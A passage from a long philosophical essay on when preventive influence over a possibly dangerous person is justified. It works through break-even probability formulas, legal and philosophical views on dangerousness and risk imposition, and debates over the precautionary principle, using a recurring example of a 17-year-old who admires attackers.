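Ferzan's requirement to wait for aggression, like her theory of liability, does not apply to open argument, so it is a reason to delay compulsory treatment but not a conversation. A general rule of waiting for aggression would forbid all preemptive influence. An imminence rule such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test likewise makes more sense for calling the police than for offering help.

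### Acting early or waiting for a signal

Simple arithmetic can show when it is better to wait. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people would each cause 200 units of harm if left alone, a total of 4,000 units. The same arbitrary units also measure the burden that influence places on people.

One option is to influence all 1,000 people early, for instance with a course of lessons. This costs 1 unit per person, or 1,000 units in total, and prevents 40 per cent of the harm, or 1,600 units. The net gain is 600 units.

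The other option is to wait for a signal, such as an attempt to buy a weapon. The signal flags 100 people, 15 of whom are dangerous. Influence at this stage has to be more intensive, so it places a burden of 5 units on each person, or 500 units in total. It succeeds with half of the dangerous people, preventing 1,500 of their 3,000 units of harm, for a net gain of 1,000. If only 5 of the 100 flagged people are dangerous, the same effort prevents 500 units of harm and imposes a burden of 500, so the net gain is zero.

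| Policy | People influenced | Harm prevented | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence everyone early | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wait for a signal that catches 15 dangerous people | 100 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wait for a signal that catches 5 dangerous people | 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Early action is therefore not always better, even though each dangerous person would cause far more harm than the influence does. The choice depends on how well the signal identifies dangerous people. Waiting and acting early are equally good if the 100 people the signal flags include 11 of the 20 who are dangerous. A signal no better than chance would flag about two of the 20, and waiting for it would lose 300 units.

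The result for early influence is also fragile, because the burden falls on so many people. If the lessons burden each person by 1.6 units instead of 1, the whole gain disappears. Mild resentment among the 980 harmless people could account for the difference, and so could the lessons backfiring in a few cases.

These figures hold only if nobody attacks before someone responds to the signal. If five of the 15 dangerous people attacked before then, the net gain from waiting would fall to about 500, slightly less than the gain from acting early. Even an accurate signal is of little use for persuasion if it appears an hour before an attack.

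Doing both would gain barely more than waiting alone, because the early lessons would already have dissuaded some of the people the late effort would have reached. Early influence would leave 12 dangerous people. If the signal then flagged three-quarters of them, or nine, along with the same 85 harmless people, the late effort would add a net 430 units, for a total of 1,030.

The arithmetic also leaves out the rights of the people influenced. Early influence reaches 980 people who would never have hurt anyone, most of whom have given no sign that they might. Waiting places a heavier burden on 85 harmless people, but if the signal is an attempt to buy a weapon, each has at least done something that an official can ask them to explain. The total is also the same whether the 1,000 people attend a lesson in which they can argue back or a company secretly changes what they read, as long as the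 burden on each person is 1 unit.

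## Combining probability and severity into a threshold

The comparison between acting early and waiting was about a policy for 1,000 people, but a mentor deciding whether to approach the 17-year-old needs a rule for one person. The simplest rule compares the burden mentoring would place on the teenager with the harm it would probably prevent.

### The break-even probability

Let *c* be the burden of an intervention on the person who receives it, and *H* the harm he would do in an attack, measured in the same units. Let *p* be the probability that he will attack if everyone leaves him alone, and *e* the share of attacks that the intervention prevents. The expected harm of leaving him alone is *p* × *H*. The intervention removes a fraction *e* of that, so it pays when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by *e* × *H* gives the threshold:

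**p > c / (e × H)**

Suppose mentoring imposes a burden of 1 unit on each person, an attack does 1,000 units of harm, and mentoring dissuades one attacker in five. The threshold is then 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200. Among 1,000 people at that level of risk, five would attack, and mentoring would dissuade one of them. That would prevent 1,000 units of harm, which equals the total burden of mentoring all 1,000 people.

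Learned Hand's formula had no term for how well an intervention works. If mentoring dissuaded only one attacker in 50, the threshold would rise to 5 per cent, and if it dissuaded nobody, no probability would justify it.

Mentoring may also backfire. Let *b* be the chance that it turns a harmless person violent, perhaps by humiliating him. The probability that he is harmless is 1 − *p*, so backfire adds (1 − *p*) × *b* × *H* to the expected cost. The intervention now pays when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *H*, which rearranges to:

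**p > (c + b × H) / (e × H + b × H)**

If mentoring turns one harmless person in 1,000 violent and the other figures stay the same, the threshold doubles to 2/201, or about 1 per cent. A mentor could work for a whole career without seeing a side effect this rare.

### Feinberg's rule and very grave harms

Joel Feinberg expressed the idea behind these formulas in *Harm to Others*, where he argued that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit conduct that risks it. He also considered the value of the conduct, which is why a society can reasonably accept more danger from an ambulance than from a street race. Feinberg did not specify how much less probable a graver harm could be, but under the simple formula, a harm ten times as grave needs only a tenth of the probability.

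| Harm of an attack, in units | Threshold with no backfire | Threshold if 1 harmless person in 1,000 turns violent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 183 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 201 |

A grave enough harm justifies intervening on everyone if interventions never backfire. If 1 person in 100,000 will commit an attack, a complete stranger has a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is above the threshold once the harm exceeds 500,000 units. An attack could plausibly do that much harm. Ten deaths count as 54,750 days on the Cambridge index, or about 1.3 million hours. An intervention as burdensome as an hour in prison would therefore be justified for the whole population even if it dissuaded only one in ten of the attackers who would each kill ten people.

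Many people would accept an hour's school lesson on those terms, but far fewer would let a company secretly adjust what the whole country reads. Yet if *c* measures only the burden people feel, the formula gives such covert steering the lowest threshold, because people barely feel an influence they don't notice. Anyone who thinks covert steering wrongs people must either add that wrong to *c* or rule out covert steering before applying the formula, as an absolute right to freedom of thought would.

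Backfire changes the result for very grave harms, because the attacks an intervention causes are as grave as those it prevents. As *H* grows, the burden *c* becomes negligible and the threshold approaches *b* / (*e* + *b*), which is about 1 in 201 here. The 17-year-old's risk was 1 in 20,000 on the earlier, generous estimate. Mentoring 20,000 boys like him would, on average, dissuade 0.2 attackers and create about 20 new ones, so it would not be justified however grave the harm.

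The threshold then depends on *b*, the rate at which mentoring turns harmless people violent. If that rate is only one in a million, the threshold can fall to about 1 in 200,000, and a grave enough harm again justifies mentoring everybody. A trial would need thousands of participants to detect even a rate of one in 1,000.

### Floud and Young on who should bear the risk

The break-even rule adds a harmless boy's burden to a passenger's death, regardless of who ought to bear either. Who ought to bear the risk was a central question in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (Floud and Young, 1981), a report on offenders whom English courts might imprison for longer than they deserved in order to protect the public. Floud and Young accepted that predictions of dangerousness had a high margin of error. But the risk of a mistake falls on potential victims if a court releases a man who may do grave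 harm, and on the man himself if it keeps him in prison, where he may lose years for nothing.

Floud and Young argued that a court may justly shift the risk from the potential victims to the offender. Their critics Bottoms and Brownsword list four conditions for doing so in *Dangerousness Debate After the Floud Report* (1982). The offender must threaten grave harm, he must be at fault, he must have caused or risked grave harm before, and there must be no less restrictive way of dealing with him. The 17-year-old has never caused or risked grave harm, so the risk stays with the public, however probable or severe the predicted harm is.

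The critics tested these conditions on quarantine. A man with a dangerous disease is not at fault, so the conditions would forbid isolating him. Floud and Young also held that people have a right to be presumed free of harmful intentions, and an innocent carrier keeps that right even while doctors isolate him. According to Bottoms and Brownsword, Floud and Young could avoid contradicting themselves only by limiting the redistribution of risk to protective sentencing. With that limit, the theory has little bearing on mentoring, but the presumption still counts in the boy's favour, since he has given nobody good reason to think that he intends an attack.

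Floud and Young also separated two senses of "false positive". A prisoner may be one in fact, because he would not have offended again, without being one by disposition, because the court was right to call him dangerous. On their view, a sound decision to detain him can be just even if he would never have reoffended. This view has some merit, since a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain isn't mistaken if the day stays dry. But detention, unlike a forecast, deprives someone of liberty, and a prisoner who would have harmed nobody loses as much whether the court's reasoning was good or bad.

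Bottoms and Brownsword also objected to the report's suggestion that public fear turns a risk into a danger from which citizens have a right to protection. In the formula, fear would increase *H* and so lower the threshold. A newspaper campaign that raised public fear could then make it permissible to restrict people who had not become more dangerous.

### The test of vivid danger

Bottoms and Brownsword built their alternative on Ronald Dworkin's theory of rights, which holds that the state owes every citizen equal concern and respect. Under this theory, only a competing right can override an individual's right, and a general benefit to the public is not enough. When a court considers protective detention, the offender's right to freedom normally takes priority, because detention is certain to take away his freedom, while releasing him only might make the public less safe.

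It can be outweighed when the danger to others is "vivid". "Dangerousness and Rights" (1983), by the same two writers, divides vividness into three parts. Seriousness is the kind and degree of injury the person threatens. Temporality covers how often he is likely to cause it and how soon he will next do so. Certainty is how sure anyone can be that this particular person will act as predicted.

These parts closely match severity, nearness and probability, but the test is meant to establish whether someone's right to safety really conflicts with the offender's right to freedom. That makes it much harder for an enormous harm to compensate for a tiny probability. An attack by the 17-year-old would be very serious, but nobody can say when it would happen, and it almost certainly never will. If he had named a mosque, gone there with a knife and promised to return, the danger would be vivid in all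 three respects.

The test has no numbers, so two judges could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a danger is vivid. Like the theory it replaced, it was designed for detention. A court may imprison someone only if his right to freedom is overridden, but it is not obvious which right must be overridden before a youth worker may offer him weekly meetings.

### Meyerson's objection to balancing

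Some lawyers defend redistributing risk by arguing that prevention is not punishment. David Woods, for instance, would shift the risk from potential victims to the people likely to harm them. Alexander Brooks thought it much worse to release a violent sex offender by mistake than to confine a harmless man by mistake. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, argues that confining the harmless man is the worse mistake, because the state itself does him an injustice. If the state releases a man who then attacks someone, it has failed to prevent another person's wrong, and its duty to prevent such wrongs is weaker than its duty not to commit injustice itself.

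She contrasts this with a runaway tram whose driver can only steer towards one person or five. The driver may count the harms because they are of the same kind, but officials who confine a harmless man to save others are choosing between different kinds of harm, which in her view cannot be measured on a common scale.

Meyerson does accept balancing when little is at stake. A legal limit on alcohol burdens some drivers who could drive safely above it, and a ban on a dog breed burdens the owners of gentle dogs. But the state may invade liberty or privacy only if the person is very likely to do grave harm soon. An offer of mentoring seems closer to the alcohol limit, while a secret search of the boy's messages invades his privacy, even if he would find the mentoring more tiresome.

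Someone who shares Meyerson's priorities but wants a numerical threshold could count each attack an intervention causes as ten times as bad as an attack it fails to prevent. In the original example, with 1,000 units of harm, this raises the threshold from about 1 per cent to 5.2 per cent. Meyerson would reject the multiplier because whoever chose ten could later choose two. Her own standard is less open to such revision, though its terms "very likely" and "near" still allow plenty of it.

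### Slobogin's sliding scale

The American legal scholar Slobogin (2011), in *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing*, proposes a "risk-proportionality principle", under which the probability and magnitude of the risk must be proportionate to the length and nature of the intervention. He argues that American law already works roughly this way, since it requires stronger justification for greater intrusions.

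His scale starts from the "reasonable suspicion" that police need before they stop someone in the street. Federal judges in one survey put this at about 20 to 30 per cent certainty that the person is about to commit some crime. That level of suspicion permits a stop of at most 20 minutes. Confinement should require perhaps 50 per cent certainty, and long confinement more. A preventive death sentence would require near certainty of a seriously violent crime. Even then it would almost never be permissible, because the state must use the least drastic means that works, and prison protects the public equally well.

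Slobogin argues that probability alone never justifies intervention. Knowing that a man is a psychopath and belongs to a gang that defends its territory might support a confident prediction of violence, but the state may not detain him until he has committed a crime or done something that poses an imminent risk of one. If officials could act on a person's condition or surroundings, even law-abiding people would have to avoid anything statistically linked to danger. He also requires the law to define in advance both the conduct that counts as a warning and the conduct it is meant to prevent, and no law has done this for admiring posts.

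For grave harms, this scale and the break-even rule set very different thresholds. Suppose that five years in prison would certainly stop a man from killing ten people. On the Cambridge index, five years in prison has a thirtieth of the weight of ten deaths, so the break-even rule would justify imprisoning him at a risk of about 3.3 per cent, while Slobogin would require a risk above 50 per cent. Of every 30 people imprisoned at the lower threshold, 29 would be harmless.

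Current methods could rarely meet his standard outside groups of known offenders. He notes that a good actuarial tool can flag 30 per cent of harmless people and miss 20 per cent of dangerous ones. For half of the people it flagged to be dangerous, more than a quarter of the group would have to be dangerous to begin with.

His starting point is also questionable. A police officer's 20 per cent suspicion is about what a man outside a jewellery shop will do in the next few minutes. A 20 per cent chance that someone will be violent in the next ten years is a much weaker reason to stop them this afternoon.

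The scale has no figure for anything milder than a street stop. *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, a review of an earlier book by Slobogin, describes how he applies the same principle to police investigations, so that more intrusive search techniques need stronger evidence. By extension, an offer of help would need a probability well below 20 per cent, and a conversation might need no minimum probability.

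### The risks that interveners impose

A prevention programme exposes every harmless member of the public to some risk of wrongful treatment. Philosophers of risk have mostly written about driving, pollution and medicine, but their principles apply to this risk as well as to the risk of an attack.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff's *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) describes the basic difficulty. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk, nobody would be allowed to drive. But if only total costs and benefits counted, a society could impose its risks on a few people for everybody else's convenience.

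In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered the principle that others may not prohibit an act that can cause harm only if the person later makes another major decision to do wrong. The principle makes an exception when the person already plans the act as a step towards that wrong. The 17-year-old's admiration hurts nobody unless he later decides to attack, so under this principle nobody may yet use force to prevent the risk he poses, however often similar boys go on to attack.

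Nozick also thought that people who restrain someone for their own safety owe him compensation for what he loses. He imagined that the public might have to keep dangerous people in pleasant surroundings, with resort hotels inside the fence. Slobogin thinks paying prisoners is politically unrealistic and regards treatment as a form of compensation, because it may shorten their confinement. Job training or medication that a prisoner wants can compensate him, but treatment meant to change his political beliefs cannot, because it is the intrusion for which he would deserve compensation.

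Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits them. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. A screening programme might meet the same condition. The hypothetical test flags 90 of the 100 dangerous people in a population of 10 million, along with 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If each dangerous person would kill ten people and mentoring dissuades one in five, the programme saves 180 lives. It lowers each citizen's chance of being killed by 1.8 in 100,000, but gives them a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongly flagged and assigned an unnecessary mentor. The programme is worthwhile for anyone who thinks death is more than about 560 times as bad as having that mentor.

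But suppose all the wrongly flagged people belong to a religious minority of 500,000. Each member then has about a one in five chance of being flagged, yet gets the same protection as people who have almost no chance of being flagged. The total burden and the number of lives saved have not changed, so the break-even rule still gives the same answer, but Hansson's principle gives a different one because the system is no longer fair.

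### Risks that come to nothing

A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the chamber is empty. John Oberdiek tries to explain why in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that imposing a risk on someone limits their autonomy, whether or not it hurts them, because it takes away safe options. In the same way, hidden traps in a field leave a walker with fewer safe paths even if he misses them all.

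One reply to Oberdiek is that a walker who crosses the field unhurt and never learns of the traps has lost nothing he cares about. The question is still open, and "Do we have rights against risks of harm?" is the first question listed by a Stockholm University research project, *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*. If Oberdiek is right, a programme that scans a boy's posts and clears him may still have wronged him, because some things he could once have written safely would now have put him on a list, although he never wrote them.

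By the same reasoning, the boy's neighbours have a weaker complaint against him, because he has laid no traps and what they can safely do tomorrow depends on a choice he hasn't made yet. If he posted their addresses with an invitation to "pay them a visit", he would already be narrowing their safe options.

The puzzle doesn't arise for most people whom a programme wrongly flags. A harmless boy who has spent a year with a mentor he did not want has borne the full burden of the intervention. That burden was certain from the start, even though the intervener didn't know whether the boy was dangerous.

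### Being certain of a small risk

A threshold has to set both how probable a harm must be and how firmly the state must prove that probability. Lawyers often discuss the two together, but a low probability can be known with certainty. Anyone who counts five red balls among 100 in a bag can be certain that the chance of drawing a red one is 5 per cent. Meyerson takes the distinction from Grant Morris. To confine mentally ill people, Morris would require proof beyond reasonable doubt of a 90 per cent chance of violence, suicide or serious self-injury within six months.

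A strict standard of proof gives little protection if the risk that must be proved is low. Under the Texas death penalty law that Slobogin criticizes, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt "a probability" that the defendant would commit further violent crimes. He points out that a less than 50 per cent chance of a simple assault could meet this requirement.

The distinction can also change the decision in an ordinary case. Suppose an assessor thinks it 60 per cent likely that a boy's risk is 10 per cent, and 40 per cent likely that it is only 1 per cent. The assessor's average estimate is 6.4 per cent. If the break-even threshold is 5 per cent, intervening is justified under the formula. A law that required strong proof of a risk above 5 per cent would not allow it, because the assessor is only 60 per cent sure that the boy's risk is that high.

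*Addington v. Texas* (1979) began when a mother asked a Texas court to commit her son to a mental hospital indefinitely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that the person is mentally ill and dangerous. This is stricter than the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. The Court rejected that standard because it would divide the risk of error about equally between the state and a person who stood to lose far more. It also declined to require the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because it doubted that psychiatry could ever supply such proof. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required the criminal standard, because the weaker one harms patients without making the public safer.

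The Court did not say what level of risk makes a person dangerous. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* collects the wording of American commitment laws and guidelines, which refer to "dangerous" people, a "likelihood" of serious harm or a "substantial risk" of it. A judge can therefore be clearly convinced that a patient is dangerous without anyone having decided whether that means a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of violence.

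Beyleveld and Brownsword argue in *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling* that the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person would otherwise have committed a crime before it restricts him. They apply this standard to restrictions on whole classes of people as well as on individuals, because a state that restricts someone as a future criminal makes an adverse moral judgement about him, even if it calls the measure risk management. They accept that algorithms may be unable to meet the standard. The state could almost never meet it for someone who has only expressed an opinion, so in practice the standard would forbid any restriction on the 17-year-old, and open argument would be the main way left to reach him.

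Even a well-proved probability may depend on facts that officials should not use. At a Texas sentencing hearing, an expert testified that Victor Saldano's Hispanic ethnicity made future violence more likely, and the jury sentenced him to death. The state later conceded the error. Monahan (2006) argues in *A Jurisprudence of Risk Assessment* that criminal courts should count only risk factors that reflect a defendant's past crimes, because punishment depends on blame. For civil commitment, which looks to the future, he would allow any factor that validly predicts violence, except race and ethnicity. If changing beliefs is like commitment, officials could count the boy's age, sex and family history against him. If it is closer to punishment, they could not count any risk factors, because he has committed no crime.

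### Where judges put the line

Experts widely agree that a threshold is a policy choice, not a scientific finding, but Monahan and Silver (2003) noticed that nobody had asked policy makers what they would choose. For *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, they surveyed 26 judges about short-term commitment of a person as a danger to others. The judges chose among five risk classes from the MacArthur Study, a large American study of violence by discharged psychiatric patients. As a group, they set the threshold at the third class, whose members had a 26 per cent chance of committing a violent act.

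That figure is approximate. In the MacArthur Study, the five classes had rates of violence of 1, 8, 26, 56 and 76 per cent over about 20 weeks. A judge who would commit people in the third class but not the second could have a threshold anywhere above 8 per cent and up to 26 per cent. The group's answer also doesn't show how greatly the judges varied, and 26 people are too few to represent a profession.

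The formula can show how much a judge implicitly values safety, given his threshold. If commitment prevents all violence while it lasts and never backfires, a threshold of 26 per cent implies that a violent act is about four times as bad as being committed, and a threshold of 8 per cent implies that it is more than 12 times as bad. *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?* instead calculates where a threshold should be, using two pilot studies of people's attitudes to each kind of mistake. Its subjects also differed widely in how many mistakes they would tolerate.

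The judges were considering short hospital stays for mentally ill people, and much of the violence in the MacArthur Study was far less serious than killing, so their answer is not a threshold for changing anyone's politics. It does give a sense of scale, since the 17-year-old's risk would have to be about 5,000 times the earlier estimate to reach 26 per cent.

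## Acting when the probability is unknown

The break-even rule and the judges' figure of 26 per cent both require an estimate of how likely violence is. Suppose the 17-year-old's forum takes up a new creed, which teaches that life is suffering and that killing strangers is a kindness. The creed is six months old and has a few hundred followers, none of whom has hurt anyone. Researchers have no earlier followers to study, so nobody can say whether one in ten will kill or none will.

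The precautionary principle is a family of rules that its supporters intend for cases where the probability of harm is unknown. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Under the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment.

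Some philosophers present precaution as an extension of the harm principle. Mill accepted "probability of damage" as a possible ground for interference, and these philosophers would also accept a harm of unknown probability if it was severe enough and scientifically plausible. That is a large extension when the supposed source of the harm is a belief, because it is plausible that almost any angry creed will eventually attract a killer.

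### Damage, knowledge and remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every precautionary principle has the same three parts. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) sets them out. The damage condition specifies the harmful effect. The knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about whether the activity causes that effect. The remedy may be a ban, a regulation or only more research.

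Different choices produce very different rules for the forum. One rule might let officials secretly change a belief if it could possibly lead someone to kill. Another might let them require a believer to see a psychologist if he has started looking for a weapon. Both are precautionary, but the first combines the weakest possible knowledge condition with one of the most intrusive remedies.

Manson used the name "catastrophe principle" for a version in which the mere possibility of catastrophic damage is enough to require the remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe only to protect themselves. Precautions might likewise lead to catastrophe. A mentor might draw a follower away from the forum and into a career in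 biology, where he one day causes a worse disaster. This is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that it be possible.

The obvious fix is to require some evidence, but Turner and Hartzell point out that this requirement can also be too strict, since a principle that demands good evidence no longer applies to the uncertain cases people wanted it for. If officials must wait until several followers have killed, by then they can estimate a probability and don't need the principle.

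### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases in which precaution is clearly reasonable. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin requires no probabilities, but it is usually too cautious. For example, it would select an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, because the first option's worst outcome is one unit better.

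Gardiner would use maximin only when four conditions hold: nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees, the options that caution rules out could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance, and he thinks the rule also fits climate change.

The new creed meets the first condition, but the 17-year-old's original admiration for attackers does not clearly meet it. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 is rough, but good enough to rule out 1 in 10. The murder of strangers is unacceptable by most standards, although societies tolerate many road deaths for convenience. It is also a realistic outcome, since lone attackers with knives have killed people before.

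How much people care about what they give up depends on the remedy. In an hour's conversation, the boy gives up almost nothing. If a company secretly controlled what he read, he would lose something most people value highly, and so would everyone else whose reading it controlled.

The hardest requirement for interventions on beliefs to meet is that the cautious option must guarantee a tolerable minimum outcome. Home insurance meets it by paying out if the house burns down. Mentoring a boy who might become violent does not, because he may attack someone despite the mentoring or even because of it.

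The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. A chemical might save the lake, fail to save it, or be unnecessary, but in every case it would harm the animals that drink there. The worst outcome of using it is a dead lake and harmed animals, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is only a dead lake, so maximin favours doing nothing. It also favours not mentoring the boy if mentoring burdens him by 1 unit and an attack does 1,000 units of harm, since mentoring might fail to prevent the attack.

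| | Mentoring would stop him | He is harmless | Nothing would stop him | Mentoring would make him violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor him | −1 | −1 | −1,001 | −1,001 |
| Leave him alone | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 0 |

A mentor who follows maximin would leave the person alone, because the worst outcome of mentoring him is one unit worse than the worst outcome of not mentoring him. A one-unit difference between worst outcomes is a strange reason to give up a good chance of preventing a murder.

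Some economists prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Without the last column, mentoring could fall short by at most 1 unit and leaving him alone by 999, so the rule selects mentoring. With the last column, mentoring could fall short by 1,001, so the rule selects leaving him alone. The decision therefore depends on whether someone counts backfire as a realistic possibility, however rare.

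### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, which hold only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, because it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which is also dangerous.

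Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, officials may not ignore the forum's followers, since one of them might kill, but they also may not send mentors, since a mentor might humiliate a harmless follower into violence. Sunstein thinks such rules seem to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others, and because a vivid outcome distracts them from its probability. For example, a panel discussing a massacre can easily picture the victims, but is less likely to picture the quiet boy who will be expelled because of its letter.

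Defenders reply that most versions of the principle require a severe danger, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. They were clearly unequal for asbestos, but an intervention on beliefs may cause the kind of attack it is meant to prevent, and nobody has measured how often.

Others suggest ignoring any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed minimum. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the contradiction remains whenever the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets that minimum.

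### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the principle conflicts with basic rules of rational choice. One version he examined requires choosing whichever option is less likely to cause a fatal outcome, and treating two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Stewart (2024) explains the proof in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

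Suppose two mentoring schemes leave the same chance of an attack, but one is less likely to get a harmless boy expelled from school. Under the second clause, the schemes are equally good. But Peterson also assumed that, other things being equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely. That assumption makes the scheme with the lower risk of expulsion better, so it contradicts the second clause.

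If a defender dropped the second clause and kept the first, no amount of freedom could compensate for even the smallest increase in the chance of an attack. A permanent curfew on all teenagers would then be required if it made one attack slightly less likely. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* gives further results showing how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

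The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's assumptions exclude the cases that matter most, in which people cannot rank the outcomes or compare their likelihoods. Stewart extended the proof to many of those cases. The proof still applies only to precise versions of the principle, and a defender can keep the principle by rejecting one of the rules of rational choice.

Peterson proposed keeping precaution as a rule about what to believe. Under this rule, when experts are unsure, decision-makers should prefer wrongly suspecting a safe chemical to wrongly trusting a dangerous one. This is sensible for chemicals because suspicion does not harm them, but a boy suspected of being dangerous may lose his friends, his place at school and his privacy. An official who believes the boy is dangerous because that is the safer belief has also abandoned the presumption of harmlessness, which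 requires good evidence before judging someone dangerous.

### Steel's test of consistency

Steel agrees with the critics that a precaution can be as dangerous as the thing it is meant to prevent. He therefore requires precautions to be proportional, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

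If officials should force a believer into treatment whenever the belief might possibly lead to a killing, the same reasoning rules out the treatment, because forced treatment might also possibly lead to a killing. The rule becomes consistent if it applies only when the believer has tried to buy a weapon and named a target. There is then specific evidence that he may kill, and no comparable evidence that treatment would make him do so. Taking the weapon away would still be more efficient if that were enough to prevent the killing.

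Steel's test therefore requires better evidence when a remedy is itself dangerous. Sunstein similarly suggests that under weak versions of the precautionary principle, slight evidence might justify only research, while stronger evidence might justify a public warning or regulation. For the new creed, slight evidence might justify reading the forum's public posts and talking to the 17-year-old about them.

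The test works only if the damage condition includes every harm that matters. If it counts only deaths, a rule in favour of secretly altering the followers' reading may pass, because nobody has reason to think the alteration would kill anyone. If it also counts serious violations of freedom of thought, the rule fails, because the alteration is certain to be such a violation, while the followers might never kill anyone.

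Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Manson complains that Steel never explains what makes an outcome catastrophic. He also worries that Steel would count the same danger two or three times, because scientists, regulators and the governments directing them would all lean towards caution. A referral could go wrong in the same way. If a teacher, a police officer and a psychologist each double the estimate they receive to be safe, an estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 becomes 1 in 2,500 without any new evidence.

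Steel uses the 2003 American invasion of Iraq to show how requiring consistency can limit the precautionary principle. If every version of the principle that recommends a preventive war also recommends against it, the principle cannot justify the war.

### The one per cent doctrine

In late 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney responded by saying that if there was a one per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty "in terms of our response".

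A one per cent chance of a nuclear attack is an enormous risk. If the bomb would kill 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, which justifies extensive police work without any special doctrine. But treating the attack as certain means acting as though all 100,000 people would otherwise die. A response that killed 10,000 people would then seem worthwhile, although it would kill ten times as many as it could be expected to save.

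The doctrine also gives a one per cent suspicion the same weight as a 90 per cent suspicion, so it cannot help an official decide which to investigate first. Officials following it would still leave the 17-year-old alone, because his estimated risk is 200 times lower than its threshold.

Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, describe the American security strategy of 2002 as precautionary because it shifted the burden of proof to hostile states, which had to show that they harboured no terrorist cells or weapons of mass destruction, or face possible attack. It is hard for a state to prove that it has no hidden weapons, and harder for a boy to prove that he will never intend to kill. Stern and Wiener recommend weighing the risks that a measure increases as well as those it reduces. They also want a body to review counter-terrorism measures in advance, as American officials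 already did for health and environmental regulations.

Pettinger (2020), in *The subjugated knowledge of Prevent*, argues that counter-terrorism has gradually moved from acting on probable dangers to acting on merely possible ones. Officials once used past events to forecast what was likely, but they increasingly act on the worst they can imagine. He finds an early example in Northern Ireland, where the authorities interned large numbers of people without trial and often overlooked clear signs of innocence. He adds that failure does not discredit this approach, because officials respond to each attack by looking for better ways to predict the next one.

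Pettinger interviewed 17 people who worked on Prevent and more than 30 former combatants from Northern Ireland. Interviews can be evidence of how officials think about risk, but not of how often they act on remote possibilities. His contrast is also too sharp in one respect, because officials do use the past. As he notes, Prevent's 22 risk factors came from studies of convicted extremists. Officials use these factors to judge whether someone resembles those offenders, but resemblance is weak evidence of how likely he is to become one.

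### When one person could kill millions

A knife attack can kill only a limited number of people. The case for precaution is strongest if technology allows one person to kill millions, because waiting for a first attack to learn how likely attacks are would then be disastrous.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in a 2008 article, "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement", and in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that it has always been easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu expect that as scientific knowledge spreads, more people will be able to do harm on a vast scale, and that only a few of them would have to want to do so to cause "ultimate harm", an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible.

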